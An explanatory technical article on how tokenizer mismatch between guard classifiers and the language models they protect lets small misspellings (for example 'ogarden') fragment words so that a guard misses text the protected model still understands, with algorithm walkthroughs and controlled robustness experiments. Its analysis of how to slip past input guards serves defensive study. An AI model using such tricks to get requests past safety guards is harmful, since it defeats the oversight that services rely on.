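# Tokenizer mismatch between guard classifiers and the language models they protect

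## How a guard classifier and a language model read the same text

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that labels text as acceptable or not before another model acts on it. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and similar services use a guard to keep requests the service should refuse from reaching their language model, called the protected model. Both models read text as tokens, which are numbered pieces of a string produced by a program called a tokenizer. Each model has its own tokenizer, and the two often split the same string in different places, which is called tokenizer mismatch. The mismatch is harmless on most text because each model learned from tokens produced by its own tokenizer. It becomes a problem when a small change of spelling splits a word into tokens that mean little to the guard, but the protected model still recognizes the word.

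### The guard's place in the sequence

The guard tokenizes the request string and computes a score, typically the probability that the text violates the service's policy. If the score is over a threshold, the service blocks the request. Otherwise, it forwards the original string without the guard's tokens, and the protected model's tokenizer splits the string again. The two segmentations (the particular ways of cutting the string) can therefore differ. Text that the guard should have flagged but passed is a false negative.

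In the system presented in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), the protected model does not start until the guard has checked the input, so the user waits for both. *SoK* (2025), which evaluates guards against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), also covers guards that run during the protected model's computation and guards that inspect its finished answer. Mismatch is mainly a concern for input, where an attacker controls the spelling. An internal probe, a small classifier that works from the protected model's intermediate values, avoids mismatch because it has no tokenizer and relies on the protected model's segmentation. However, according to *COGNIT-Guard*, a probe fits only one protected model, and that model has to process the text before the probe can classify it.

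Small standalone guards are encoders, networks with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters (learned numbers) that process the whole text in one pass and output scores directly. Each token draws on the tokens before and after it. Large standalone guards are language models, usually with billions of parameters, that work from left to right and write their verdict as text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) introduces an encoder guard with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with six language-model guards of 7 to 27 billion. The encoder picks whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" is more probable, which amounts to a threshold of one half, and a second check on harm categories can turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one. On five sets of test prompts, it averaged an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 87.7, against 89.4 for the best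 of the large guards and 69.6 for the worst. It took 26 milliseconds to process a 64-token input, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B.

Parameter count only partly explains that gap. *RealGuard* (2026) lists 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3-8B, which generates about three tokens per verdict, and 792 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning first. These timings come from a different set-up, so the 26 and 29 millisecond figures are not directly comparable. Still, a language-model guard that answers in a word or two is evidently not slow, though it uses far more memory.

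### From string to vectors

Hugging Face's open-source library runs many of these tokenizers, and its documentation page *Tokenizer* describes the process as a pipeline. First, a normalizer rewrites the text. It may lowercase letters, strip accents, clean up spaces, or replace one form of a character with another in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the world's characters. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, the normalizer of BERT-uncased, a version of Google's 2018 encoder, turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". Some tokenizers skip this step, including the standard Llama tokenizer, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025).

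Next the tokenizer splits the text into words, using rules that vary between models. BERT's rule splits "Hello, how are  you?", which has two spaces before "you", into six items, with the comma and question mark separate, and drops the extra space. The rule for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, keeps each space at the front of the word that follows and makes the extra space a separate item. Google's T5 splits only at spaces, so the comma stays attached to "Hello".

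The tokenizer then splits each word into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, but rarer ones are split further, so "annoyingly" might become "annoying" and "ly". The tokenizer replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary and adds a few special tokens, such as a marker for the start of the text. The tokenizer of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, converts "Hello world" to 9906 and 1917.

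Token numbers are arbitrary labels. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) compares three current Chinese model families whose tokenizers all contain the same 256 single-byte tokens; Qwen numbers them from 0 to 255 and MiniCPM5 from 22 to 277. A guard therefore could not pass its token numbers directly to a protected model that uses a different numbering. Two tokenizers that differ only in numbering still split every string identically, so that difference does not count as a mismatch here.

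In the last step, the model uses each token number to select one row of an embedding table, and the network computes with the learned values in that row. By the figures in *One Byte, One Token* (2026), the table in Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 rows of 5,120 values, about 1.27 billion numbers in total. How the tokenizer splits the text determines which rows the model uses. In an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a tokenizer that splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s" lets the model reuse what it learned about "dog", but the model has to combine the two pieces. A tokenizer with "dogs" in its vocabulary puts both into one row. Fragmentation occurs when a familiar word splits into pieces that carry little of its meaning, and the later layers then have to reassemble the word from context, if they can.

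The embedding table also explains why guards often use a different tokenizer from the model they protect. Developers rarely train a guard from scratch, and instead fine-tune a pretrained encoder or language model by continuing its training on labelled examples. The table they inherit has one row for each token in the original vocabulary, so if they replaced the tokenizer, the rows would no longer match the tokens. Zaratiana and colleagues added three marker tokens to their encoder's vocabulary and resized the table to fit, which is about as much as most developers would want to change. A guard released this year can therefore use a tokenizer chosen in 2018 for other purposes.

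### One string, many tokenizations

The canonical tokenization of a string is the segmentation that a tokenizer normally gives it. The vocabulary nearly always permits others, which are called non-canonical. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the word "revolution" and a toy vocabulary of the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization is the single token "revolution", but the word can also be split into "re", "v", "ol", "ution" or into ten single letters. There are eight non-canonical segmentations in total, because "re", "ol" and "ution" can each be kept whole or split into letters.

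The valid tokenizations of a string *x* under a vocabulary *V* are the sequences of pieces *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ from *V* that join to form exactly *x*. The tokenizer's encoding function τ maps *x* to one of them, the canonical tokenization τ(*x*), and the rest are non-canonical. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Broken Tokens?* that, for real vocabularies, the number of valid tokenizations generally grows exponentially with the length of the text.

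Tokenizer mismatch in a deployed service is normally a disagreement between two canonical tokenizations, the guard's and the protected model's. Someone typing into a chat window can choose the string but not how a tokenizer splits it. A misspelling such as "Revoluton" is therefore a new string with its own canonical tokenization under each tokenizer, not a non-canonical tokenization of "Revolution".

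### The algorithms and the models that use them

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a vocabulary from a training text. It starts with single characters, repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, and records the merges in order. To segment a new word, it splits the word into characters and applies the merges in the same order.

Byte-level BPE does the same with the 256 possible byte values instead of characters. Computers store all text as bytes, so no input falls outside the vocabulary.

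WordPiece also grows its vocabulary by merging, but it gives priority to pairs that occur more often than the frequencies of their parts would predict. To segment a word, it takes the longest vocabulary piece that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest.

Unigram instead starts with a large set of candidate pieces, each with a probability, and discards the least useful. To segment a word, it picks the split with the highest total probability.

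BPE and WordPiece can choose different first merges on the same text. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* uses a toy text in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. BPE merges "u" and "g" first because they are the most frequent pair, with 20 occurrences. WordPiece divides each pair's frequency by the product of the frequencies of its parts. "Ug" scores 20 / (36 × 20), or 0.028, and "gs" scores 5 / (20 × 5), or 0.050, so WordPiece merges "g" and "s" first.

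Labels for tokenization algorithms are unreliable, so it is worth checking which algorithm a model really uses. SentencePiece, often listed as an algorithm, is a software library that can run either BPE or Unigram. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) mentions only a SentencePiece vocabulary carried over from DeBERTa-v2, Microsoft's earlier encoder, and Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v2* identifies the algorithm as Unigram. *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper on Meta's retrained version of BERT, describes BERT's original vocabulary as character-level BPE, but *BERT* (2018) describes it as WordPiece. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the paper on Google's Gemma 2 describes a Unigram tokenizer, while the released code specifies BPE.

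*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa, explicitly names Unigram as the model's tokenization algorithm. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), most current open language models use either byte-level BPE or a SentencePiece tokenizer that falls back to bytes for characters it lacks. Gemma 3's tokenizer is the second kind, and it also uses BPE.

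| Model family | Algorithm | Vocabulary (approx.) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece | 30,000 | *BERT* |
| DistilBERT | WordPiece | as BERT | Hugging Face |
| RoBERTa | byte-level BPE | 50,000 | *RoBERTa* |
| DeBERTa-v2, DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram | 128,000 | Hugging Face; *DeBERTaV3* |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Unigram | 250,000 | *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* |
| Llama 3 | BPE | 128,000 | *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*; Hugging Face |
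| Gemma 3 | BPE | 262,000 | *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*; Hugging Face |
| Qwen3.8-27B | byte-level BPE | 248,000 | *One Byte, One Token* |

A guard built on BERT, DeBERTa-v3 or XLM-RoBERTa uses a different tokenization algorithm from nearly every open language model it might protect. A guard built on RoBERTa uses the same algorithm as most of those models, but its vocabulary is much smaller than that of the recent ones.

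### Where mismatch comes from

Two tokenizers with identical vocabularies can split a word differently if they use different algorithms. For example, their vocabulary might contain single letters plus "un", "do" and "und". WordPiece takes the longest matching piece from the left, so it splits "undo" into "und" and "o" (ignoring the marks it puts on pieces inside a word). A BPE tokenizer that ranks the merge "d" + "o" first, then "u" + "n", then "un" + "d", produces "un" and "do", because the "d" needed for "und" is already part of "do". Unigram chooses the most probable split, which is also "un" and "do" if those pieces are common and "und" is rare.

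Two tokenizers that use the same algorithm can also split text differently if their vocabularies differ. BPE tokenizers with different training texts and vocabulary sizes have different merges. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to be a single token in a tokenizer trained on the open web than in one trained on carefully edited text. Word-splitting rules also matter, because in most tokenizers a token cannot cross a boundary between words. GPT-2's rule separates "we" from "'ll", so "we'll" can never be one token, whereas the rule for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, allows it.

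The third source is the normalizer, which changes the string before segmentation begins. BERT-uncased's normalizer turns "Café" into "cafe" before the WordPiece step, while a Llama tokenizer keeps the capital and the accent. The normalizer for Qwen 3 merges a letter and a separate accent mark into one character. The one for XGLM, another multilingual model, also converts many styled characters to plain ones, such as a superscript 2 to an ordinary 2. A thorough normalizer may help a guard by recovering a plain word from a decorated one, but it may also hurt the guard by erasing a distinction that the protected model keeps.

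In practice, the sources of mismatch occur together. The tokenizers of BERT-uncased and Llama 3 differ in algorithm, vocabulary and normalizer, so when a guard with BERT's tokenizer fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which difference caused it. Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own comparison of off-the-shelf tokenizers.

### Mismatch and ability

A difference in ability between the two models is separate from all three. Suppose the guard and the protected model share a tokenizer, and somebody types "bicylce". Both models receive the same tokens, say "b", "icy", "l" and "ce". The protected model, with billions of parameters and a training text full of typing errors, may well connect those pieces with bicycles, while a guard with a hundred million parameters may not. If it doesn't, the service gets a false negative that looks just like one caused by tokenizer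 mismatch, but changing the guard's tokenizer might not fix it.

It is unclear how much this ability depends on model size. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in the same way with the same tokenizer, and tested them on simple questions with misspellings, odd characters and other everyday variations. The bigger models did better on the clean questions, but the share of that accuracy lost to the variations was similar across sizes, at 26, 26 and 22 percent. However, robustness did change with size for noise, the category that includes typos and dropped characters and is the closest in their test to the problem guards face.

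Zheng and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions in random non-canonical tokenizations. Qwen-2.5 kept 93 percent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 88 percent and OLMo-2 73 percent. The models ranked in the same order on normal input. Further experiments suggested that models process the odd segmentations as misspellings and still recover the meaning. Training seems to matter a good deal to this robustness, though the three models also had different tokenizers, and none was a guard classifier.

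Telling the two causes apart in a particular case requires holding one constant. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests a single model on several tokenizations of the same string, so any difference in its output must come from the segmentation. Conversely, if a weaker and a stronger model are given the same tokens, any difference in their output must come from the models.

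## Theory: what one added letter does under each algorithm

A classifier that detects gardening questions might have "garden" as a single token in its vocabulary and have learned from its training examples that this token is strong evidence of a gardening question. If somebody types "ogarden", most people would read past the stray letter, but the classifier may not. That depends first on whether its tokenizer still produces "garden" as one token or splits those letters across tokens.

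The effect of one added letter depends on how the tokenizer segments a string, which is a separate choice from how its developers built the vocabulary. *Greed is All You Need* (Uzan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) notes that the segmentation method often goes unspecified. In principle, a segmentation method can be used with a vocabulary built by a different algorithm. WordPiece's segmentation rule works with any subword vocabulary, according to *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024), and *LangMAP* (2026) fits Unigram probabilities to a vocabulary that may come from BPE. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), which introduced Unigram, classifies WordPiece as a variant of BPE, but the two segment "ogarden" by quite different rules.

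### WordPiece: the longest piece from the left

Google developed WordPiece for Japanese and Korean speech recognition, and Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) adopted it for translation in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) describe BERT's version in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*. It splits a word by repeatedly taking the longest matching piece from the left. Pieces that begin inside a word carry the prefix "##", so "johanson" becomes "johan" and "##son".

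The correctly spelled "garden" matches a whole vocabulary piece and becomes one token. For "ogarden", suppose the longest piece that matches the start is "og". The tokenizer then splits the remaining "arden" into "##ar", "##d" and "##en", if those are the longest matches at each step. It does not produce "o" followed by "##garden", because "og" already includes the "g" and no later step goes back.

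WordPiece keeps "garden" whole in "ogarden" only if its vocabulary contains "##garden" and has no piece longer than "o" that matches the start of "ogarden". If "og" is in the vocabulary, the tokenizer uses it instead of "o", regardless of how common "og" is.

Under this rule, a letter added at the end does much less damage. "Gardeno" starts with "garden", so unless the vocabulary contains "gardeno", the tokenizer takes "garden" first and then "##o". The classifier still receives the "garden" token it was trained on.

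### BPE: merges in order of priority

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE from a data-compression method. In its toy example, BPE learns merges from four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to an end-of-word marker, the next two build "lo" and then "low", and the fourth builds "er" at the end of a word. A tokenizer with these four merges splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

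For the gardening classifier, suppose training produced six merges, in this order of priority:

| Merge | "garden" | "ogarden" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | g, a, r, d, e, n | o, g, a, r, d, e, n |
| 1. e + n | g, a, r, d, en | o, g, a, r, d, en |
| 2. a + r | g, ar, d, en | o, g, ar, d, en |
| 3. o + g | no change | og, ar, d, en |
| 4. g + ar | gar, d, en | no change |
| 5. gar + d | gard, en | no change |
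| 6. gard + en | garden | no change |

The third merge joins the "g" to the stray "o". This leaves no free "g" for the fourth merge, so the tokens that the last two merges need are never formed.

If the third and fourth merges are swapped, the first two still turn "ogarden" into o, g, ar, d, en. The merge g + ar then applies next and gives o, gar, d, en. The merge o + g can no longer apply because the "g" is already part of "gar", and the remaining merges produce "gard" and then "garden". The result is o, garden. The string and the vocabulary are the same in both cases, and only the order of the two merges differs.

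Standard BPE applies the highest-priority merge wherever its pair occurs in the text, a procedure that Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) call "essentially global" in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*. Position only breaks ties, as in "aaa", where a merge of a + a joins the first two letters and leaves the third. People sometimes explain BPE's trouble with added letters by saying that it reads a word from left to right, but this describes WordPiece.

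Berglund and van der Merwe also compare two common implementations. Google's SentencePiece library looks for the highest-priority merge again after every merge, while Hugging Face's code applies one merge everywhere it can before moving on. The two always produce the same tokens if the merge list is "proper", meaning that every multi-letter part of a merge is the product of an earlier merge, but they can differ otherwise. Both versions of the garden list are proper, so the choice of library would not change either result.

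A program can compute BPE from left to right, which may be where the confusion comes from. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) gives an algorithm that processes text one byte at a time and produces exactly the same tokens as the standard method, but it has to check merge priorities as it goes. In the example, one of its conditions, "priority dominance", requires g + ar to outrank o + g before "gar" can form at the end of "ogar". This condition fails with the original list, where o + g ranks third and g + ar ranks fourth, but is met after the swap.

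The added "o" can also break the word at a later merge. Once "gar" has formed, "garden" would break if o + gar ranked above gar + d, and once "gard" has formed, it would break if o + gard ranked above gard + en. The word stays intact if, at each stage, the merge that extends its front part to the right ranks above any merge that would join that part to the letter on its left.

A merge like o + g ranks high because "og" is frequent in unrelated words such as "dog", "log" and "program". *GreedTok Is a 0.3287-Approximation, and Greedy Tokenizers Lose Order $1/\log k$* (2026) calls this a boundary merge. In its example, "ab" is frequent elsewhere, so the algorithm merges it early. In "xaby", that merge then blocks both "xa" and "by". The paper is about how much compression a greedy vocabulary can lose, but the same mechanism breaks "garden".

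An added letter can also change tokens far from where it was inserted. Berglund and van der Merwe give a list of three merges, c + ab, then ab + c, then a + b, under which text added on the left can change tokens any distance to the right. Under SentencePiece's rule, "abcabc" becomes abc, abc, but "cabcabc" becomes cab, cab, c. That list is not proper, and in their random tests such changes often spread only a finite distance. In English, the changes usually stop at the edge of the word because the tokenizer splits text into words first. Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so changes may spread further in those languages.

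### Unigram: the highest total

Unigram picks the most probable split. Kudo's method treats the pieces in a split as independent, so the probability of a split *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ is the product *p*(*x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₘ). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so each extra piece lowers the sum, and the most probable split is the one whose sum is closest to zero.

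Suppose the log-probabilities are −5 for "o", −9 for "garden", −8 for "og", −6 for "ar", −5 for "d" and −6 for "en", and −6 for each of the other single letters. Kudo's method always keeps single characters in the vocabulary so that words have at least one valid split. The split o + garden scores −14, while WordPiece's split, og + ar + d + en, scores −25. With natural logarithms, this gap of 11 makes the first split about 60,000 times as probable, so "garden" stays a single token.

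There are 64 ways to cut a seven-letter word, and the number doubles with each further letter. Unigram avoids listing them by using the Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Let *B*(*j*) be the best score for the first *j* letters, with *B*(0) = 0. Then

*B*(*j*) = max over *i* < *j* of [ *B*(*i*) + log *p*(letters *i*+1 to *j*) ],

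where the maximum covers only those stretches of letters that are in the vocabulary. The algorithm fills in the scores in order and records the last piece of each best split. The two right-hand columns below show what changes if the vocabulary also contains "ogard" at −7.

| Text so far | Best score | Last piece | Best score with "ogard" | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | −5 | o | −5 | o |
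| og | −8 | og | −8 | og |
| oga | −14 | a | −14 | a |
| ogar | −14 | ar | −14 | ar |
| ogard | −19 | d | −7 | ogard |
| ogarde | −25 | e | −13 | e |
| ogarden | −14 | garden | −13 | en |

To recover the split, the algorithm starts at the last row and works back. Without "ogard", the last piece is "garden", and removing it leaves "o". In the second row, the best split of "og" is the single piece "og", which WordPiece also chose. But Viterbi has also kept the score for "o", which is used in the last row. According to Song and colleagues, the computation grows only with the length of the text times the length of the longest piece.

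With "ogard" in the vocabulary, ogard + en scores −13 and beats o + garden at −14. Unigram then splits "garden" too, so it is not completely immune to an added letter.

The general condition is as follows. Let *w* be a word that the tokenizer keeps whole when it stands alone, and let it appear with text *a* before it and *b* after it. Write *B*(*a*) and *B*(*b*) for the best scores of those two parts. The tokenizer keeps *w* as one piece if

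*B*(*a*) + log *p*(*w*) + *B*(*b*) > *C*,

where *C* is the best score of any split in which some piece crosses an edge of *w*. No other splits need checking. They cut *w* into smaller pieces between its own edges, and the tokenizer already prefers the whole word to any of those.

For "ogarden", *a* is the letter "o" and *b* is empty, so the left side is −14. Only six pieces could cross the edge, and each would need a certain log-probability to win:

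| Crossing piece | Letters left over | Their best score | Log-probability needed to break "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| og | arden | −17 | above +3 (impossible) |
| oga | rden | −17 | above +3 (impossible) |
| ogar | den | −11 | above −3 |
| ogard | en | −6 | above −8 |
| ogarde | n | −6 | above −8 |
| ogarden | none | 0 | above −14 |

A log-probability cannot be above zero, so "og" can never split "garden" here, however common it is. Under BPE, by contrast, the rank of o + g alone was enough to split it. The piece "ogard" could split "garden" here too, but it would have to be almost three times as common as "garden", which is hard to imagine in real English. The last row covers added letters that make a different word. "Train" is common enough to be correctly chosen over "t" + "rain".

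The condition assumes that the tokenizer keeps the correctly spelled word whole. That is normal for a piece in a Unigram vocabulary, because each round of pruning during training removes any piece that is not its own best segmentation (Land and Pinter, 2025, *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*). They describe the pruning as a local heuristic, because removing one piece can change the best split of another. The final cut uses probability alone. A word in the vocabulary may therefore still be split, so it is safer to run the tokenizer on "garden" than to look the word up.

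### The three rules on one vocabulary

The three rules can split "ogarden" differently even with the same vocabulary, here the single letters plus "en", "ar", "og", "gar", "gard" and "garden" (ignoring the "##" marks). WordPiece gives og, ar, d, en. BPE gives either that split or o, garden, depending on the order of the merges. Unigram gives o, garden with the probabilities above, as long as "gar" and "gard" are not so common that it would also split the correctly spelled "garden".

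More generally, when a letter is added to the front of a word, all three algorithms keep the word intact if no vocabulary piece spans the boundary between the letter and the word. If a spanning piece matches the text, WordPiece always uses one and loses the word. BPE loses the word only if the merge across the boundary comes early enough in the merge order, and Unigram only if the split that uses such a piece has the better total score. With a shared vocabulary, WordPiece is therefore the most vulnerable of the three to a letter added at the front.

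The theory gives no fixed ranking of BPE and Unigram, because a single badly placed merge or very common piece can change the result for either one. Real tokenizers also have different vocabularies, so their failure rates have to be measured.

### Word-start markers

Even when "garden" stays in one piece, it may not be the same token as before. Most tokenizers mark where words begin so that they can restore the spaces later, and the marker is part of the piece. Wu and colleagues put an underscore at the start of each word, which turns "Jet makers feud" into _J, et, _makers, _fe, ud. The SentencePiece library replaces each space with a visible symbol much like an underscore and then treats it as an ordinary character (*SentencePiece*, 2018). BERT instead marks the pieces inside a word.

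In all these schemes, "garden" at the start of a word and "garden" inside a word are separate vocabulary entries with different numbers, so the model uses a different row of the embedding table for each. A table in Kudo's paper shows this for "Hello World", where "world" is number 255 when it carries its marker and 12295 when the marker is a separate token.

When Unigram splits "ogarden" into "_o" and "garden", the classifier gets the unmarked form, while nearly all of its gardening examples contained "_garden". Whether that matters depends on what the model learned about the unmarked form before fine-tuning. With SentencePiece, that form can appear after an opening bracket or a hyphen, so a large pretraining corpus probably contains enough cases for the model to learn that the two forms are related. This is probably a milder problem than fragmentation.

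The marker also affects whether the word stays a single token. In the Unigram example, the −9 must be the score of the unmarked piece, "garden". If "_garden" scores −9 but "garden" only −12, and "_o" scores −5, the total drops to −17. That still beats the split that starts with "og", but a piece like "_ogard" would now need only −11 to win. If the vocabulary has no unmarked "garden", the word cannot stay a single token after an added letter under any of the three algorithms.

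With BPE, a marker for the preceding space can help keep the original word in one token. Suppose the string is " ogarden", as it would be in the middle of a sentence, and the merge list begins with space + o. That merge attaches the "o" to the space before o + g can apply. The "g" stays free for the later merges, and the result is " o", "garden", even with the other six merges in their original order. The same misspelling can therefore split "garden" into pieces at the start of a message but leave it whole in the middle of one.

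Sennrich and colleagues mark the end of the word instead. If the tokenizer still keeps "garden" whole after a letter is added to the front, the token is the same as before, because it still ends the word. Adding a letter to the end would change the token.

### What bytes change

UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores each unaccented English letter as one byte. Byte-level BPE with the same six merges therefore applies them in the same order as the character version and also splits "ogarden" into og, ar, d, en.

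If WordPiece can't match part of a word, such as a character its vocabulary lacks, it discards the pieces it has found and replaces the whole word with one "unknown" token. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the tokenizer matches the first three letters of "abcz", has no piece for the "z", and returns only the unknown token. Wu and colleagues limited their basic characters to about 500 for Western languages and mapped the rest to an unknown character, to avoid filling the vocabulary with very rare ones.

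Byte-level BPE never gets stuck in this way. If no normalizer removes the accent from "gardén", the "é" is two bytes, so the merge e + n does not apply, and the six merges give "gard", two single bytes and "n". The classifier still gets some information from "gard", but it no longer receives the whole-word token.

A few models don't use merges. ByT5, which Altıntaş and colleagues include in their comparison, uses single bytes as its tokens. For such a model, "ogarden" is one extra number followed by the same six numbers as "garden". The added letter can't break up a whole-word token because the model has none, but the model has to assemble every word from its letters, even when the word is spelled correctly.

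### Why fragments mislead a classifier

Suppose a deliberately simple classifier starts from −2, adds a weight for each token, and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. "Garden" has a weight of +4, "water" has +1, and everything else in "How often should I water my garden?" has 0. The total is 3, which gives a 95 percent probability that the question is about gardening. If "garden" becomes "ogarden" and the tokenizer splits it into four fragments with zero weight, the total is −1 and the probability falls to 27 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, the classifier misses the question.

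Fragments such as "ar" and "en" have weights near zero because they also appear in words like "car", "large", "open" and "children", so they were no sign of gardening in the training examples. The other words in the message still count. If the question also mentioned "soil" and "seedlings", at +1 each, the total would be +1 and the classifier would catch it at 73 percent. A real guard combines its tokens in a far more complicated way and may be able to put "og", "ar", "d" and "en" back together. But its labelled examples did little to train it to do so, because "garden" nearly always appeared as a single token.

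Some fragments are worse than uninformative because the model has had little or no training on them. Sennrich and colleagues found that their vocabulary contained "safeguar", a leftover from building "safeguard". Every occurrence in the training text was merged into the full word, so the translation model was never trained on the fragment by itself. They found no such fragments in their test data. In the garden example, "gard" could be a leftover of this kind, and a spelling like "gardén" would then produce it as a token whose embedding had barely changed during training.

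Besides breaking words less readily, Unigram may also break them in more useful places. Land and Pinter measured how many of the boundaries between meaningful parts of English words each tokenizer reproduced. With vocabularies of 32,768 pieces, Unigram reproduced 61 percent and BPE 19 percent, although the two produced almost the same number of tokens. So when Unigram splits a word, the pieces are more likely to be parts such as "garden" and "er", which a classifier can use. Their test used correctly spelled words, and an added letter might well narrow the gap.

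Some direct evidence suggests that models depend on the segmentation they trained on. Steger and colleagues took a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on canonical tokenizations, and tested it on random non-canonical ones. Its accuracy fell by 29.8 percent. Many of their test questions are about the letters inside words, which probably makes the drop larger than it would be for a classifier that only needs to identify the topic. They also cite an earlier argument that large models gain some robustness from messy pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on a small, curated dataset can introduce new weaknesses. If that is right, guards fine-tuned on fairly clean examples could have such weaknesses too.

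The protected model may handle the same string better. Suppose the guard uses WordPiece and receives og, ##ar, ##d, ##en, while the protected model uses BPE with g + ar ranked above o + g. The protected model receives "o" and "garden", so the original word is intact as a single token. If its merges were in the original order, it would receive og, ar, d, en, much the same fragments as the guard, and would have to infer the word from them.

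## Controlled experiments on language models: changing only the tokenizer or the segmentation

Released language models differ in more than their tokenizers. Llama 3 and Qwen 3, for example, also differ in size, training text and length of training, so if one handles misspellings better, its tokenizer may not be the reason. Researchers have avoided this problem in two ways. Some have trained models that are alike except for their tokenizers and compared their answers to altered questions. Others have taken a single trained model and changed only how the same text is split into tokens.

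### Fourteen tokenizers in otherwise identical models

Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models, each with a different off-the-shelf tokenizer. All the models have the architecture of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion parameters outside the embedding table, and were trained on documents in the same order in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. If two tokenizers share a token, their models started training with the same embedding for it. The models are named below after their tokenizers, so "mBERT" is a left-to-right language model, not an encoder, that uses the WordPiece tokenizer of Google's multilingual BERT.

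The amount of training text varied, because each model trained on about 100 billion tokens and a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which uses single bytes, trained on 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with XGLM's tokenizer trained on 477 gigabytes.

The test starts from 40 very easy questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week, which nearly all the models answer correctly. Native speakers translated them and then altered them in ways that real users might. With additional maths and science questions, this makes about 5,000 items. For each one, the model picks the most probable of several given answers. The relative accuracy drop is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses on the altered questions:

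drop = (*A*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ − *A*ₐₗₜₑᵣₑd) / *A*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ

A model that gets 95 percent of the normal questions right and 80 percent of the altered ones has a drop of 15/95, or 0.16. A negative drop means the model did better on the altered questions.

The table gives the drops for three kinds of alteration to English text. "Noise" covers typing errors, dropped letters, missing spaces, scanning errors and look-alike characters. "Repeated letters" are letters that people double or triple for emphasis, and "old spellings" are forms like "capitall". The tokenizer types come from the paper's appendix, except for Gemma-2, which is listed here as BPE to match its released code.

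| Tokenizer | Type | Noise | Repeated letters | Old spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | its own method | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Comma | BPE | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| ByT5 | single bytes | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Tekken | BPE | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
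| Qwen-3 | BPE | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2 | BPE | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3 | BPE | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| BLOOM | BPE | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Aya | BPE | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

On noise, the tokenizer families overlap almost completely. The BPE tokenizers range from 0.11 to 0.19, and the Unigram, WordPiece and byte tokenizers all fall within that range. Only TokenMonster falls outside it, and only slightly. TokenMonster looks ahead before choosing a split, and it gives a word the same token with or without a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency helps. But TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on the normal English questions, at 88 percent, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

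The ranking in the noise column is not very firm either. The researchers trained the Llama-3.2 version three times from different random starting values, and its drop on English noise was 0.09, 0.09 and 0.14. That spread of 0.05 from chance alone is nearly as large as the 0.06 gap between the Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers. The table lists one of these three models at 0.15, so the two analyses apparently scored noise differently. The researchers also retrained four of the BPE versions on identical text instead of an equal number of tokens. Comma, which had clearly been the best of the four, fell to third as its drop grew from 0.11 to 0.13. The drop shrank from 0.16 to 0.15 for Gemma-2, from 0.15 to 0.12 for Llama-3.2 and from 0.16 to 0.12 for Qwen-3.

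The ranking also depends on the kind of noise. The mBERT version has the largest drop of all fourteen, 0.24, both when a typist hits a neighbouring key and when a typist leaves out spaces. On typos such as "doctro" for "doctor", its drop is 0.11, smaller than for eight of the others. Comma has the smallest drop on neighbouring keys, 0.05, but one of the largest on typos, 0.20.

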